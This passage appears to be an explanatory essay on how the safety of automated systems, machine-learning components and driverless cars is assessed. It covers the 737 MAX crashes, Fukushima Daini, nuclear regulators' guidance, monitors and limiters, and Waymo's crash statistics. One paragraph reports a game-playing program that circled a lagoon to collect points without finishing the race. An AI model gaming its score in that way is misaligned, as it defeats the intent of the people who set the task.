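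On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave readings about 20 degrees too high. The readings triggered MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading triggered MCAS. The two accidents killed 346 people.

In its hazard assessment, Boeing assumed that if MCAS acted wrongly, the pilots would recognise the unwanted movement within seconds and correct it, if necessary by cutting the power to the motor that moved the tail. On this basis, it classified the fault in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". US rules prohibit designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, but they are less strict about major faults. It was therefore acceptable for MCAS to rely on a single sensor only because Boeing assumed that pilots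 would correct the fault.

Boeing had tested the fault in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the tests reproduced only the nose-down movement, not the faulty sensor. In the accidents, the sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts about speed and altitude. The crews had to work out which of several apparent problems was real. According to a US House of Representatives committee, a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

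The day before the Lion Air crash, different pilots had the same problem on the same aircraft, but they cut the power to the motor and landed safely. So two of the three crews known to have faced the fault in flight failed to recover. Three cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but if pilots failed only once in 100 times, the chance of at least two failures among three crews would be about 0.0003.

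The accidents show what can happen when designers rely on a human action without first finding out whether people can perform it. They aren't evidence that pilots are less reliable than equipment, since faulty equipment created both emergencies. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle becomes too steep.

### People as a source of safety

At Fukushima Daini, a Japanese nuclear power station with four reactors, people saved the plant in a way its designers hadn't planned. Daini is about 12 km south of Fukushima Daiichi, where three reactor cores melted after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011. Daini's reactors shut down automatically, but the tsunami disabled the seawater pumps that removed heat from three of them. One external power line still worked, so the operators could read their instruments and keep water flowing into the reactors,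 but they couldn't remove the heat, and pressure was building up.

The automatic shutdown had worked, but the staff still had to restore cooling. Led by the site superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, they checked which equipment had survived and sent for new motors, mobile generators and cable. They laid about 9 km of heavy cable, largely by hand, in roughly a day, along a route through the flooded site that no automatic system could have found. When they saw pressure rising fastest at one reactor, they changed their plan to restore its cooling sooner. By 15 March all four reactors were cool and stable.

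The British psychologist James Reason, best known for his work on human error, also described people as heroes whose adjustments and recoveries keep systems out of trouble. Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, argues that safety specialists pay too much attention to the few occasions when things go wrong. In his view, things usually go right because people adapt to conditions that designers didn't foresee. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) similarly argues that specialists use training, procedures and automation to control variation in what people do, but that few of these methods would work without that variation.

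The Energy Institute's examples show that this flexibility can help, as when operators skipped an awkward sampling step they didn't need, or cause harm, as when two operators merged their independent checks into one.

Rescues are also easier to remember than failed attempts. Workers at Daiichi improvised as well, using car batteries to power instruments and fire engines to pump water, but three cores still melted. They had lost almost all their electricity, so the quality of the staff doesn't explain the difference between the two plants. At Three Mile Island, the operators thought they were rescuing the plant when they turned down the emergency cooling. To estimate how reliable people are at rescuing plants, researchers would need to count all the attempts, including those that failed or made things worse. A list of rescues leaves out the number of opportunities, as does the share of accidents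 due to human error.

The records may also omit successes, because few people write a report when an operator notices an odd noise and prevents a fault. So nobody knows whether people rescue plants more or less often than the famous cases suggest.

Even a good estimate wouldn't let a company claim credit in advance for the next rescue, because an analyst can study whether a crew will start a particular pump but not whether it will manage a repair that nobody has imagined. A company can still make rescues more likely by keeping spare cable, portable pumps and enough people who understand the plant. In 2012 the NRC ordered American nuclear plants to prepare portable equipment for disasters worse than they were designed to withstand. A designer who removes the last operators from a site should consider who would use such equipment.

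### Comparing whole systems

Automation can change how well the remaining people perform. A fair comparison therefore has to cover everything that delivers the safety function before and after automation, including the people who maintain the equipment and those who step in when it fails.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant has an automatic cooling system that operators must often adjust by hand. The adjustments keep them in practice, and they recover from 19 out of 20 failures. A new system fails half as often and needs no adjustment, but the operators lose practice and recover from only half of its failures.

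| | Existing system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic equipment fails | 1 in 1,000 demands | 1 in 2,000 demands |
| Operators then fail to recover | 1 in 20 times | 1 in 2 times |
| Cooling fails altogether | 1 in 20,000 demands | 1 in 4,000 demands |

The new equipment is twice as reliable, yet the plant loses its cooling five times as often. If the equipment failed less than once in 20,000 demands, the plant would be safer than with the old system even if the operators never recovered from a failure. But ONR normally accepts no claim better than one failure in 10,000 demands for a single computer-based system. At that limit, the company would have to show that the operators recover from at least half of the failures to match the old system.

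The calculation assumes that the equipment's failure doesn't also make recovery harder. On the 737 MAX, the sensor failure that triggered MCAS also produced the confusing alerts, which made recovery harder. The table also leaves out new mistakes, such as a technician reconnecting the new system wrongly after a test. An analyst would have to add the probability of these mistakes to the total.

Budzyń and colleagues could detect a fall in performance because the centres had records from before the software arrived. A company that wants to know whether its operators have become worse at taking over likewise has to test them before it installs the new equipment, because it can't measure their old performance once they have lost practice.

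## Why a machine-learning component does not inherit the reliability of engineered systems

The cooling example assumed that the company knew how often its new equipment would fail. The company could find this out for a temperature switch, because engineers can specify exactly what the switch should do, list the ways it can break and test it. A machine-learning component is also engineered equipment, but it lacks most of these advantages.

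To build a component that finds people in camera images, for instance, engineers collect thousands of images labelled "person" or "no person" and run a program that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers mostly match the labels. Nobody writes down how to recognise a person. Engineers usually train the model once, before installation, and then leave it fixed. A component that kept learning in service would be even harder to justify, because the company would have to show that every change it might undergo was safe.

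### What the component lacks

A shutdown switch has to act above a set temperature. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a second report by Adelard for ONR, argues that no such rule exists for recognising a person in an image, and that if engineers could write one, they would probably put it into ordinary software instead of using machine learning. The written requirement may be no more precise than "find people in the image", so the training examples, including any mistakes in them, become the real specification.

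When a program learns by trying to maximise a score, that score is its specification. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016) describes a program that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game. The developers wanted it to win races, but they trained it to maximise points, which the game awards for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

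Engineers also know how a switch can fail. They know that a machine-learning detector will sometimes miss a person or report one who isn't there, but they can't list the circumstances in which it will do so. Zech and colleagues (2018) found a failure mode that few engineers would have listed in models that look for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Such models could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. Pneumonia was far more common in the images from one hospital than in those from another, so a model could improve its results by recognising the hospital instead of the disease. In three of five comparisons, the models did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals.

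If a switch trips correctly at 300°C and at 310°C, engineers can expect it to trip at 305°C, so a few well-chosen tests cover many cases. Azulay and Weiss (2019) showed, however, that widely used image-recognition models could change their answers drastically when a picture moved by a few pixels. A tester therefore can't assume that a machine-learning component will handle an image correctly just because it handled two very similar ones. Adelard warns that such a component could also react to slight noise on a steady signal, making its output swing back and forth.

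A model also tends to work best on the kinds of input that were common in its training data, so its failure rate depends on the mix of inputs it receives. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector misses one person in 1,000 in clear air and one in ten in smoke. If 1% of the images are smoky, it misses about one person in 500. If a fire makes half of them smoky, it misses about one in 20, although the detector has not changed.

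The University of Michigan's hospital used software to warn doctors of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to Finlayson and colleagues (2021), the hospital switched the software off in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its patients so much that the software was raising spurious alerts. For a nuclear plant, the worrying inputs are those that come with a fault, because the protection exists to handle them but they are rare in the plant's records. Engineers can add examples of faults to the training data, but a test meant to estimate reliability still has to match the real mix of demands.

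Finally, updating a model can invalidate earlier test results. Engineers who correct ordinary software can often show that the change affects only one part of it, but retraining a model can change any of its answers. Even presenting the same examples in a different order can produce a significantly different model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked two versions of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, whether various numbers were prime. The March 2023 version was right 84% of the time and the June version 51%. A company that had tested only the March version would have had little idea how the June version would perform.

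Repeating the tests takes a lot of work, because a person usually has to decide the right answer for each one. If labelling an image takes a minute, labelling the 46,050 needed to support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands takes nearly 770 hours. The company could reuse the labelled images after the next update, but if developers keep adjusting a model until it passes the same tests, it may do well only on those tests.

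A machine-learning component keeps some of a machine's advantages. A fixed model always gives the same answer to the same input, and it doesn't get tired. Designers can also sometimes choose which mistakes it will tend to make. For example, they can set a face-recognition system to keep a door locked when the match is doubtful, which helps as long as a locked door is the safe outcome.

### Adelard's judgement in 2026

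A company using such a component would still have to provide the two kinds of evidence that ONR expects for safety software, and Adelard explains why both would be weaker. It is hard to show that developers followed good practice when that practice is still changing quickly. Even developers who follow it can't remove errors step by step, because the model's behaviour comes from training, not from design decisions that people can inspect. An independent team can check that the code running the model won't crash, but it can do little with the trained model except test it from the outside.

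Adelard concludes that it is "very unlikely to be feasible" to build enough confidence in a machine-learning component itself. But it states the problem in two ways that aren't equivalent. In one passage, it says that a component can't currently achieve the reliability of conventional software for all but the simplest applications. In its conclusions, it says that nobody can show that a component does so. Its reasons, unclear requirements and the limits of testing, support only the second claim.

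Adelard therefore wants the safety case to concentrate on the whole system, including the other equipment and the people. It sets out three claims that a company could make:

1. The system can tolerate the component's failures.
2. The component could cause a hazard, but other equipment or people prevent it.
3. The component could cause a hazard, but it removes a greater risk.

A company can combine these by preventing some hazards and arguing that the benefits justify the rest.

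Failures are easiest to tolerate when the component has no safety function, for instance if it only looks for patterns in maintenance records. Even then, the company has to consider whether an operator might act on a wrong result. A robot's failures may also be tolerable if it works in an enclosed area where it can't damage anything important. But showing that failures are harmless isn't enough to justify the component. As Adelard points out, a random number generator would also be harmless if every possible output were safe. The company must also show that the component is better than conventional equipment.

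To argue that a component removes a greater risk, a company has to show what using the component gains. Adelard discusses three possible gains: the component does something previously impracticable, does an existing job better, or takes over a task from a person, perhaps one that involves exposure to radiation. Some of these gains depend on components failing independently. Replacing one large vehicle with several small driverless ones reduces the damage from a single crash, but if they all run the same model, one fault could affect every vehicle. Developers could train each vehicle's model slightly differently, but they couldn't predict how much this would help, and they would have to test each version separately.

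Adelard suggested in 2021 that ONR clarify EHF.2, but its 2026 section on risk trade-off, a natural place to follow this up, doesn't mention the principle. The section leaves the comparison of risks to existing guidance on decision-making. It says that a company automating a human task is unlikely to succeed if the component's failures, or recovering from them, would be far more dangerous than the task itself. If the failures and the recovery are both harmless, the component may be acceptable. Many safety functions will fall between these extremes.

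The same section also considers a component that checks an operator's decisions. Adelard expects the operator to have the final say if the two disagree, because the component's reliability is so hard to demonstrate. EHF.2, by contrast, tends to favour equipment.

### Putting a limit around the component

The simplest way to stop a component from causing a hazard is to limit what it can do. Suppose a machine-learning controller heats a tank by adjusting a steam valve, and saves energy by predicting how the temperature will change. The tank becomes dangerously hot only if the valve opens more than 60%, so engineers fit a separate electronic limiter that stops it from opening further, whatever the controller commands. Like the safety device in the earlier example, the limiter has a hidden failure once in a million hours, or about once in 114 years, and staff test it every year.

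The tank overheats only if the controller commands too much steam while the limiter is broken. If such commands come at random, d times a year on average, and staff test the limiter every T years, the chance that one comes after the limiter breaks but before the next test is:

1 − (1 − e^(−dT)) ÷ (dT)

With one command and one test a year, this is 0.37. The limiter breaks once every 114 years, so the tank overheats about once every 310 years.

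| How often the controller commands too much steam | How often the tank overheats |
| --- | --- |
| Once in ten years | Once in 2,400 years |
| Once a year | Once in 310 years |
| Ten times a year | Once in 127 years |
| All the time | Once in 114 years |

Even a controller that always commanded too much steam couldn't overheat the tank more often than the limiter failed. The company therefore needs no evidence about the controller to claim that the tank will overheat no more than once in 114 years. The claim depends on the limiter's failure rate, the limiter's independence from the controller and the calculation that 60% is safe.

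To claim a rate of once in 2,400 years, the company would need to show that the controller commands too much steam only once in ten years, which brings back the original difficulty. Improving the limit would usually be easier. For example, engineers could install a narrower pipe that can't carry too much steam, which is a passive measure and so at the top of ONR's order of preference.

The limiter doesn't make the controller good at saving energy, so that claim still needs evidence about the controller. It also doesn't stop the controller from opening and closing the valve every few seconds, which might eventually crack the tank by repeatedly heating and cooling it. Engineers could add a second limit on how quickly the valve moves. If the controller operated several valves, they would have to show that every combination of permitted settings was safe. If opening a valve to 80% were safe in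 winter but only 60% were safe in summer, a fixed limit would have to stay at 60% all year, which might reduce the benefit.

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), a companion report, gives another example, in which a machine-learning component can shut the plant down and a conventional system or an operator provides backup. If the component can only add shutdowns, a missed fault leaves the plant no less protected than it would be without the component, as long as nobody has weakened the conventional system because the new one is there. But false alarms cause unnecessary shutdowns, so the company still needs some evidence that the component is reliable.

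### What monitors can detect

When a fixed limit would be too restrictive, designers can add a monitor that checks for signs of trouble and triggers a response. Adelard describes monitors for the component's environment, internal health and behaviour.

An environment monitor checks that conditions are within the operating domain. Checking a temperature is easy, but checking a camera image is difficult because "good enough light" has no simple definition. Software can check for unfamiliar images, but it learns what is familiar from the training data, so it may have the same gaps as the component. Adelard advises against relying heavily on such software for now. Engineers may do better to control the environment, for instance by installing lamps and a light meter.

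A health monitor checks the component's internal state for signs of uncertainty. Many models give a confidence value with each answer, but answers with a value of 95% are not necessarily right 95% of the time. Developers often train the model to produce this value in the same way as its other outputs, so it can be wrong for the same reasons. Adelard says that nobody should treat the value as a probability or use it to calculate reliability.

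A behaviour monitor compares the component's outputs with limits that engineers know to be safe. It can block a command that would drive a robot out of its permitted area. But if the component reports that a corridor is empty, a conventional monitor generally can't verify that, because a monitor that could would make the component unnecessary. The monitor may also block an action that is correct but unusual.

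Monitoring works much better when checking an answer is easier than finding one. For example, a component might propose a sequence of movements for a robot, and conventional software could simulate the sequence and reject it if it led to a collision. The component could then fail often without causing harm, provided the simulation was accurate.

In other cases, it is hard to know how much a monitor reduces the risk. Suppose a component gives a dangerous output once in 100 demands, and the monitor catches 90% of the types of failure that engineers have found in testing. If those types account for all the dangerous outputs, one will get through about once in 1,000 demands. If they account for only half, and the monitor catches none of the others, one will get through about once in 180. Engineers are most likely to have overlooked plausible wrong answers, which a monitor is also likely to miss.

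In its route map, Adelard rates the risk of using a component by how serious its failures would be and how easily they can be detected. A component with a minor effect on safety functions moves from low to medium risk if its failures are hard to detect, and one with a significant effect moves from medium to high. Adelard leaves out how often the component fails, because this may be hard to determine.

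A monitor also needs a fallback. Sometimes the plant can simply stop. Otherwise, a person will probably have to take over, because usually no conventional system can do the component's job.

### Standards in 2026

Adelard considers standards for machine learning too immature to be a solid basis for assessing these systems. The closest thing to a general guide is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024). It covers AI used inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and in the design of safety functions. The steam valve and its limiter are an example of the second use.

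TR 5469 is a technical report that gives information and guidance. ISO and IEC are developing it into a series called TS 22440, whose first part is to contain requirements. According to the project description in *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, engineers should use this part together with the existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says that the series will include details on machine learning. The work was still in progress in 2026. The comment period closed on 11 April that year for the draft of Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which gives examples of application.

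Carmakers have had their own specification, ISO/PAS 8800, since 2024. It covers danger from faulty hardware, development errors and outputs that aren't good enough. The last of these matters for machine learning because a detector can miss a pedestrian even when nothing in it has broken. Adelard thinks the specification's principles are useful to the nuclear industry, although it doesn't apply there directly. ISO's list of new projects (2026) includes a proposed first part on definitions and concepts, so even the basic terms are still under discussion.

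In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a second version of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024 and proposed a third in June 2026. In November 2025, it also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it expects to maintain the current level of safety. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply these specifications to the different areas of aviation, but the agency's list of recent work in a September 2026 conference paper doesn't include that proposal.

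EASA (2026) says that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations". EASA wants evidence that a system works safely and reliably within its declared operating domain, including evidence about the data used to train it. But if somebody fully and independently verifies the output of an AI-based tool, the tool may not need formal qualification. As in Adelard's approach, a company needs less evidence about the AI if something else reliably catches its mistakes.

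### When no conventional system can do the job

Supporters of machine learning can object that a temperature switch is the wrong comparison. No conventional device can reliably find a person in a cluttered camera image, so the alternative to a machine-learning component is a person. People lack the switch's advantages too. Nobody can write down exactly how a guard recognises an intruder, or list everything that might make the guard miss one. A guard may also do badly in unfamiliar conditions, and one who passed a test last year may be out of practice today.

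Adelard and EASA both accept part of this argument. Adelard expects some of the greatest benefits to come from tasks that neither conventional software nor operators can practicably do, although it thinks these will also be the hardest to validate. EASA says some applications allow safety improvements that conventional methods couldn't achieve.

The objection is weaker if designers can remove the need to recognise anything. For example, they could fence off a robot and fit a gate that cuts its power when opened, instead of using a camera to stop the robot when someone approaches. Engineers can specify and test the gate's switch in the usual way.

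Where no such alternative exists, a machine-learning component that replaces people can be an improvement without being as reliable as conventional software. Adelard's judgement is less of an obstacle in these cases because it compares machine-learning components with conventional software, for which ONR may accept a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands. If guards miss one intruder in 50, a company could support a claim that the component misses no more than one in 100 with 459 tests without a failure, and somebody could label that many images in a day. The images would still have to represent the real mix of conditions, and the company would need equally good evidence about the guards.

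## Comparing a machine-learning component with the people it would replace

If guards miss one intruder in 50, a component that misses one in 100 is an improvement only if both figures describe the same job. A company could easily make a misleading comparison by testing its component on clear daytime pictures but judging the guards by what they missed at night, or by counting missed intruders and false alarms as equally serious mistakes.

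### Setting up a fair comparison

A fair comparison takes seven steps:

1. Define the safety function.
2. Give the component and the people the same task under the same conditions.
3. Choose which people to compare it with.
4. Weight mistakes by their consequences.
5. Decide in advance how much better the component must be, or how much worse it may be.
6. Report the range of failure rates that fits the results, as well as the average.
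7. Examine rare but dangerous conditions separately.

Suppose operators watch video of a steam pipe and close a valve if the pipe leaks, and a company wants a machine-learning component to do this instead. The safety function is closing the valve in time, so the test has to measure that as well as whether the leak is recognised. The component and the operators should see the same footage, including the same poor light and dirt on the lens. If the operators can normally also hear a leak or send someone to look, the test has to let them do so, because the company would lose those checks by replacing them.

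The company could compare the component with an average operator, a competent one or the best. The average is right for predicting whether accidents will become more or less common. But it is a low standard if some operators are badly trained, since the company could train them. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard for driving. It requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which excludes drunk drivers from the comparison.

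The result of the comparison can depend on how much weight each kind of mistake is given. In this table, the component misses fewer leaks than the operators do but often closes the valve when there is no leak.

| Per year | Operators | Component |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaks missed | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Valve closed without a leak | 1 | 20 |
| All mistakes | 1.5 | 20.2 |
| Harm, if a missed leak counts 100 times as much | 51 | 40 |
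| Harm, if a missed leak counts 50 times as much | 26 | 30 |

The component makes over 13 times as many mistakes as the operators, yet it is the better choice if a missed leak is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary closure. If a missed leak is only 50 times as bad, the operators are better. A company that chooses this weight after seeing the results can therefore decide the outcome of the comparison. It can do the same by waiting until then to choose the margin by which the component must outperform the operators.

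Averages can also mislead when there are few tests. Suppose the component misses 4 leaks out of 200 (2%) and the operators miss 5 out of 100 (5%). At 95% confidence, the component's true miss rate could be as high as 4.5% and the operators' as low as 2%. If the two were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the component would still occur about one time in seven.

If only five of the 200 leaks happened in the dark, the component could catch all five and still be missing up to 45% of such leaks. The company would need many more examples of leaks in the dark before it could claim anything about them, however good the overall result.

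### How far a car has to drive

Driving is a useful case because drivers and driverless cars do the same job on the same streets, and researchers can count their crashes. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, how many miles such a comparison needs. They used the same formula as for testing software, with each mile as one test. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so for 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse:

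n = ln(1 − 0.95) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

The cars have to cover this distance without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

The required distance grows with each death, even if the cars are safer than people. The cars need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim after one death, and about 578 million after two.

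It takes much longer to show that self-driving cars are somewhat safer than people. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars actually caused 20% fewer deaths, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating this at 95% confidence. If they caused only 5% fewer, they would have to drive 215 billion. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% reduction in them. Kalra and Paddock also noted that fewer miles might be enough if the public accepted cars that could be slightly worse than people, as long as everyone expected them to be better.

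The human rate also changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 for 2022. At the 2022 rate, 224 million miles without a death would be enough to pass the test, which has become easier because human drivers have got worse since 2013.

A commentator at Driverless Future objected that RAND should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. This would lower the human rate and raise the distance by roughly 9%. However, a crash between two cars counts once in national crash figures, though it involves two drivers, whereas a company records how often its own cars are involved in crashes. According to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet's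 crashes with the first figure makes the fleet look about 1.8 times as bad as it is.

### Using evidence from before the test

RAND's calculation leaves out everything engineers knew about the car before it was first driven. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety specialists, a researcher argues that this is unrealistic because nobody would develop an autonomous vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence in it. He and his colleagues instead asked how much the driving adds to that confidence.

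Analysts can answer this with Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability and updates it as results come in. The ordinary version requires a probability for every possible death rate, and nobody could justify all of those. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the car causes no more than a tenth as many deaths as people do". The analyst then assumes the least favourable set of probabilities that fits the statement. ONR's 2021 review by Adelard lists the method among ways to strengthen reliability claims.

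Let p be the human death rate per mile, ε the lower rate that the engineers hope they have achieved, and θ their confidence in it before the test. In the least favourable case, a good car's rate is exactly ε and a bad car's is only just above p, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. After n miles without a death, the analyst can be at least this confident that the car is no worse than people:

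θe^(−εn) ÷ (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn))

The table shows how far the car has to drive without a death before this reaches 95%, if ε is a tenth of the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

| Confidence before the test that the car is ten times safer | Miles needed without a death |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 75% | 188 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Strong evidence beforehand can save about 200 million miles compared with RAND's figure. With weak evidence, the car has to drive further than RAND calculated. (The two results don't mean quite the same thing, because RAND's 95% isn't the probability that the car is safe enough.)

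The 90% has to come from evidence about how the developers built and checked the car, because the method can't supply it. Adelard found that kind of evidence weak for machine learning. If an analyst simply assumes 90%, most of the result follows from that assumption.

One death can also eliminate the engineers' 90% confidence. In the least favourable case, that confidence rested entirely on the possibility that the car never kills anyone, which the death disproves. To avoid this, analysts also have to state in advance the lowest death rate they think is achievable.

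The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor the roads change. The researcher on the mailing list thinks working out what the evidence would show under such ideal conditions is still useful. If the evidence wouldn't support a company's claim even then, the claim is certainly too optimistic.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares the number of crashes they had with the number that average local drivers would have had over the same distance. It counts every crash involving one of its cars, whoever was at fault. The intervals in the table do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

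| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag went off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

These differences are much too large to be due to chance. They are consistent with two peer-reviewed papers by Kusano and colleagues, who include Waymo researchers. Over 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer crashes with injuries (2024). Their second paper (2025) covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes by type. According to Waymo's summary, there were 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

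The newest figures still vary a lot by type of crash.

| Crashes with an injury | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian hit | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Only one vehicle involved | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist hit | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist hit | 43 | 8 | 82% |

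Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are now rear-end collisions. A careful driver can avoid hitting the car in front but has less control over being hit from behind. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied crashes involving driverless cars from several companies and found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car struck another vehicle about 0.12 times as often as it was struck (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), compared with a ratio of 1 for human drivers.

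### Crashes that nobody reports

For most of this period, American regulators required driverless car companies to report even minor contact, while human drivers often don't report a crash. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. Comparing all these reports with police records would make Waymo look far worse than it is.

Waymo deals with this by concentrating on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, which people are more likely to report. It also raises the human injury-crash rate to allow for a government estimate that 32% of such crashes are not reported to the police. This adjustment makes Waymo look slightly better. Without it, average drivers would have had about 700 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for serious-injury or airbag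 crashes, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, used a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each driverless car crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They ignored damage to expensive sensors, since ordinary cars don't have them. They judged that 22% of 736 crashes would or might have been reported. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 64 of these involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles.

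The 64 Waymo crashes the researchers counted work out at 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human drivers' rate of 4.06. Their judgements about each crash were subjective, but they would have had to count about 203 crashes for Waymo's rate to match the human one.

The companies also write the crash descriptions and leave things out. Jang had a language model sort the descriptions by a similar rule. It classified 46% of the crashes in which the company had named a police force as not worth reporting, because the description didn't mention the police. Teoh and colleagues may therefore have counted too few crashes, though probably not by enough to cancel a difference this large. Their study is a preprint that no journal has accepted yet.

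### Different roads, drivers and passengers

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways for both its own cars and human drivers, because its cars have driven few miles on them. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Crash rates are generally higher in dense districts, so a taxi fleet working mainly there would look unfairly bad against a citywide average. Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. None of the cities has much snow.

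The results for San Francisco show how much such choices matter. Waymo calculated that its injury-crash rate there was 90% lower than human drivers', its largest such reduction in any city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that IIHS found only a 35% reduction there, compared with 76% in Phoenix. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than human drivers'.

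The two analyses cover different years and different kinds of crash. IIHS also compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area, without giving more weight to the streets Waymo uses most, which may explain part of the gap. Both methods show an overall advantage for Waymo, but any precise figure for a single city needs an explanation of how the researchers calculated it.

Critics also object to using average human drivers as a benchmark, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some argue that the comparison mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change the current situation, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

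Older cars' lack of modern safety equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage over human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo. Over 25.3 million miles, injury claims for Waymo were 92% lower than for all drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models. But people driving new cars still drink and look at their phones, so the study doesn't show that Waymo would meet the British standard of a careful and competent driver.

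Waymo's cars are also often empty, on their way to a passenger or a charger, so there are fewer people to injure in a crash. Jang found that 52% of driverless car crashes involved an empty vehicle. In the sample Jang used to compare severity, 28% of driverless cars' crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. When the driverless car had passengers, 44% of crashes injured someone. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the difference in severity between driverless cars and human drivers.

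Injuries avoided because a car was empty are a real benefit, but they don't show how well the software drives. Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injuries. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the reduction in injuries.

### Who did the counting

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo, which has an interest in the result. The company publishes its crash lists and mileage so that others can repeat the calculations. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Infobae that summaries of such data can still serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures and minor incidents.

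The IIHS study is more independent, but it relies on Waymo's own mileage figures because no law requires companies to publish them. Waymo's website also quotes an IIHS officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". A Waymo spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the study confirmed the company's earlier analyses. The study does support those analyses on the main point, though it found a somewhat smaller reduction across a broader range of crashes. Researchers can't make the same check on Waymo's competitors until those companies publish their mileage.

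### Too few deaths to compare

Companies reported no deaths in driverless car crashes during the IIHS study. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in that period, so at 95% confidence its true death rate could still have been as high as 6 per 100 million miles, over five times the human rate that RAND used.

Since then, Waymo has almost reached RAND's 275 million miles. But that calculation applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries. It says it hasn't yet driven far enough to compare deaths separately. RAND's figure is also based on a national average that includes freeways and country roads, so it isn't the right benchmark for city streets.

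Even counting deaths takes judgement. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo travelling the other way, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Waymo's rule is to count crashes regardless of fault, so such a death would count. If researchers left it out, they would also have to leave out similar deaths involving human drivers.

The normal approximation that RAND used for its larger estimates is inaccurate for such small numbers. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes another method for fleets with between zero and ten fatal crashes, but a better method can't make up for too few miles of driving. The large fall in serious injuries makes it likely that deaths have fallen too, but that is an inference from a different measure.

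### When every car makes the same mistake

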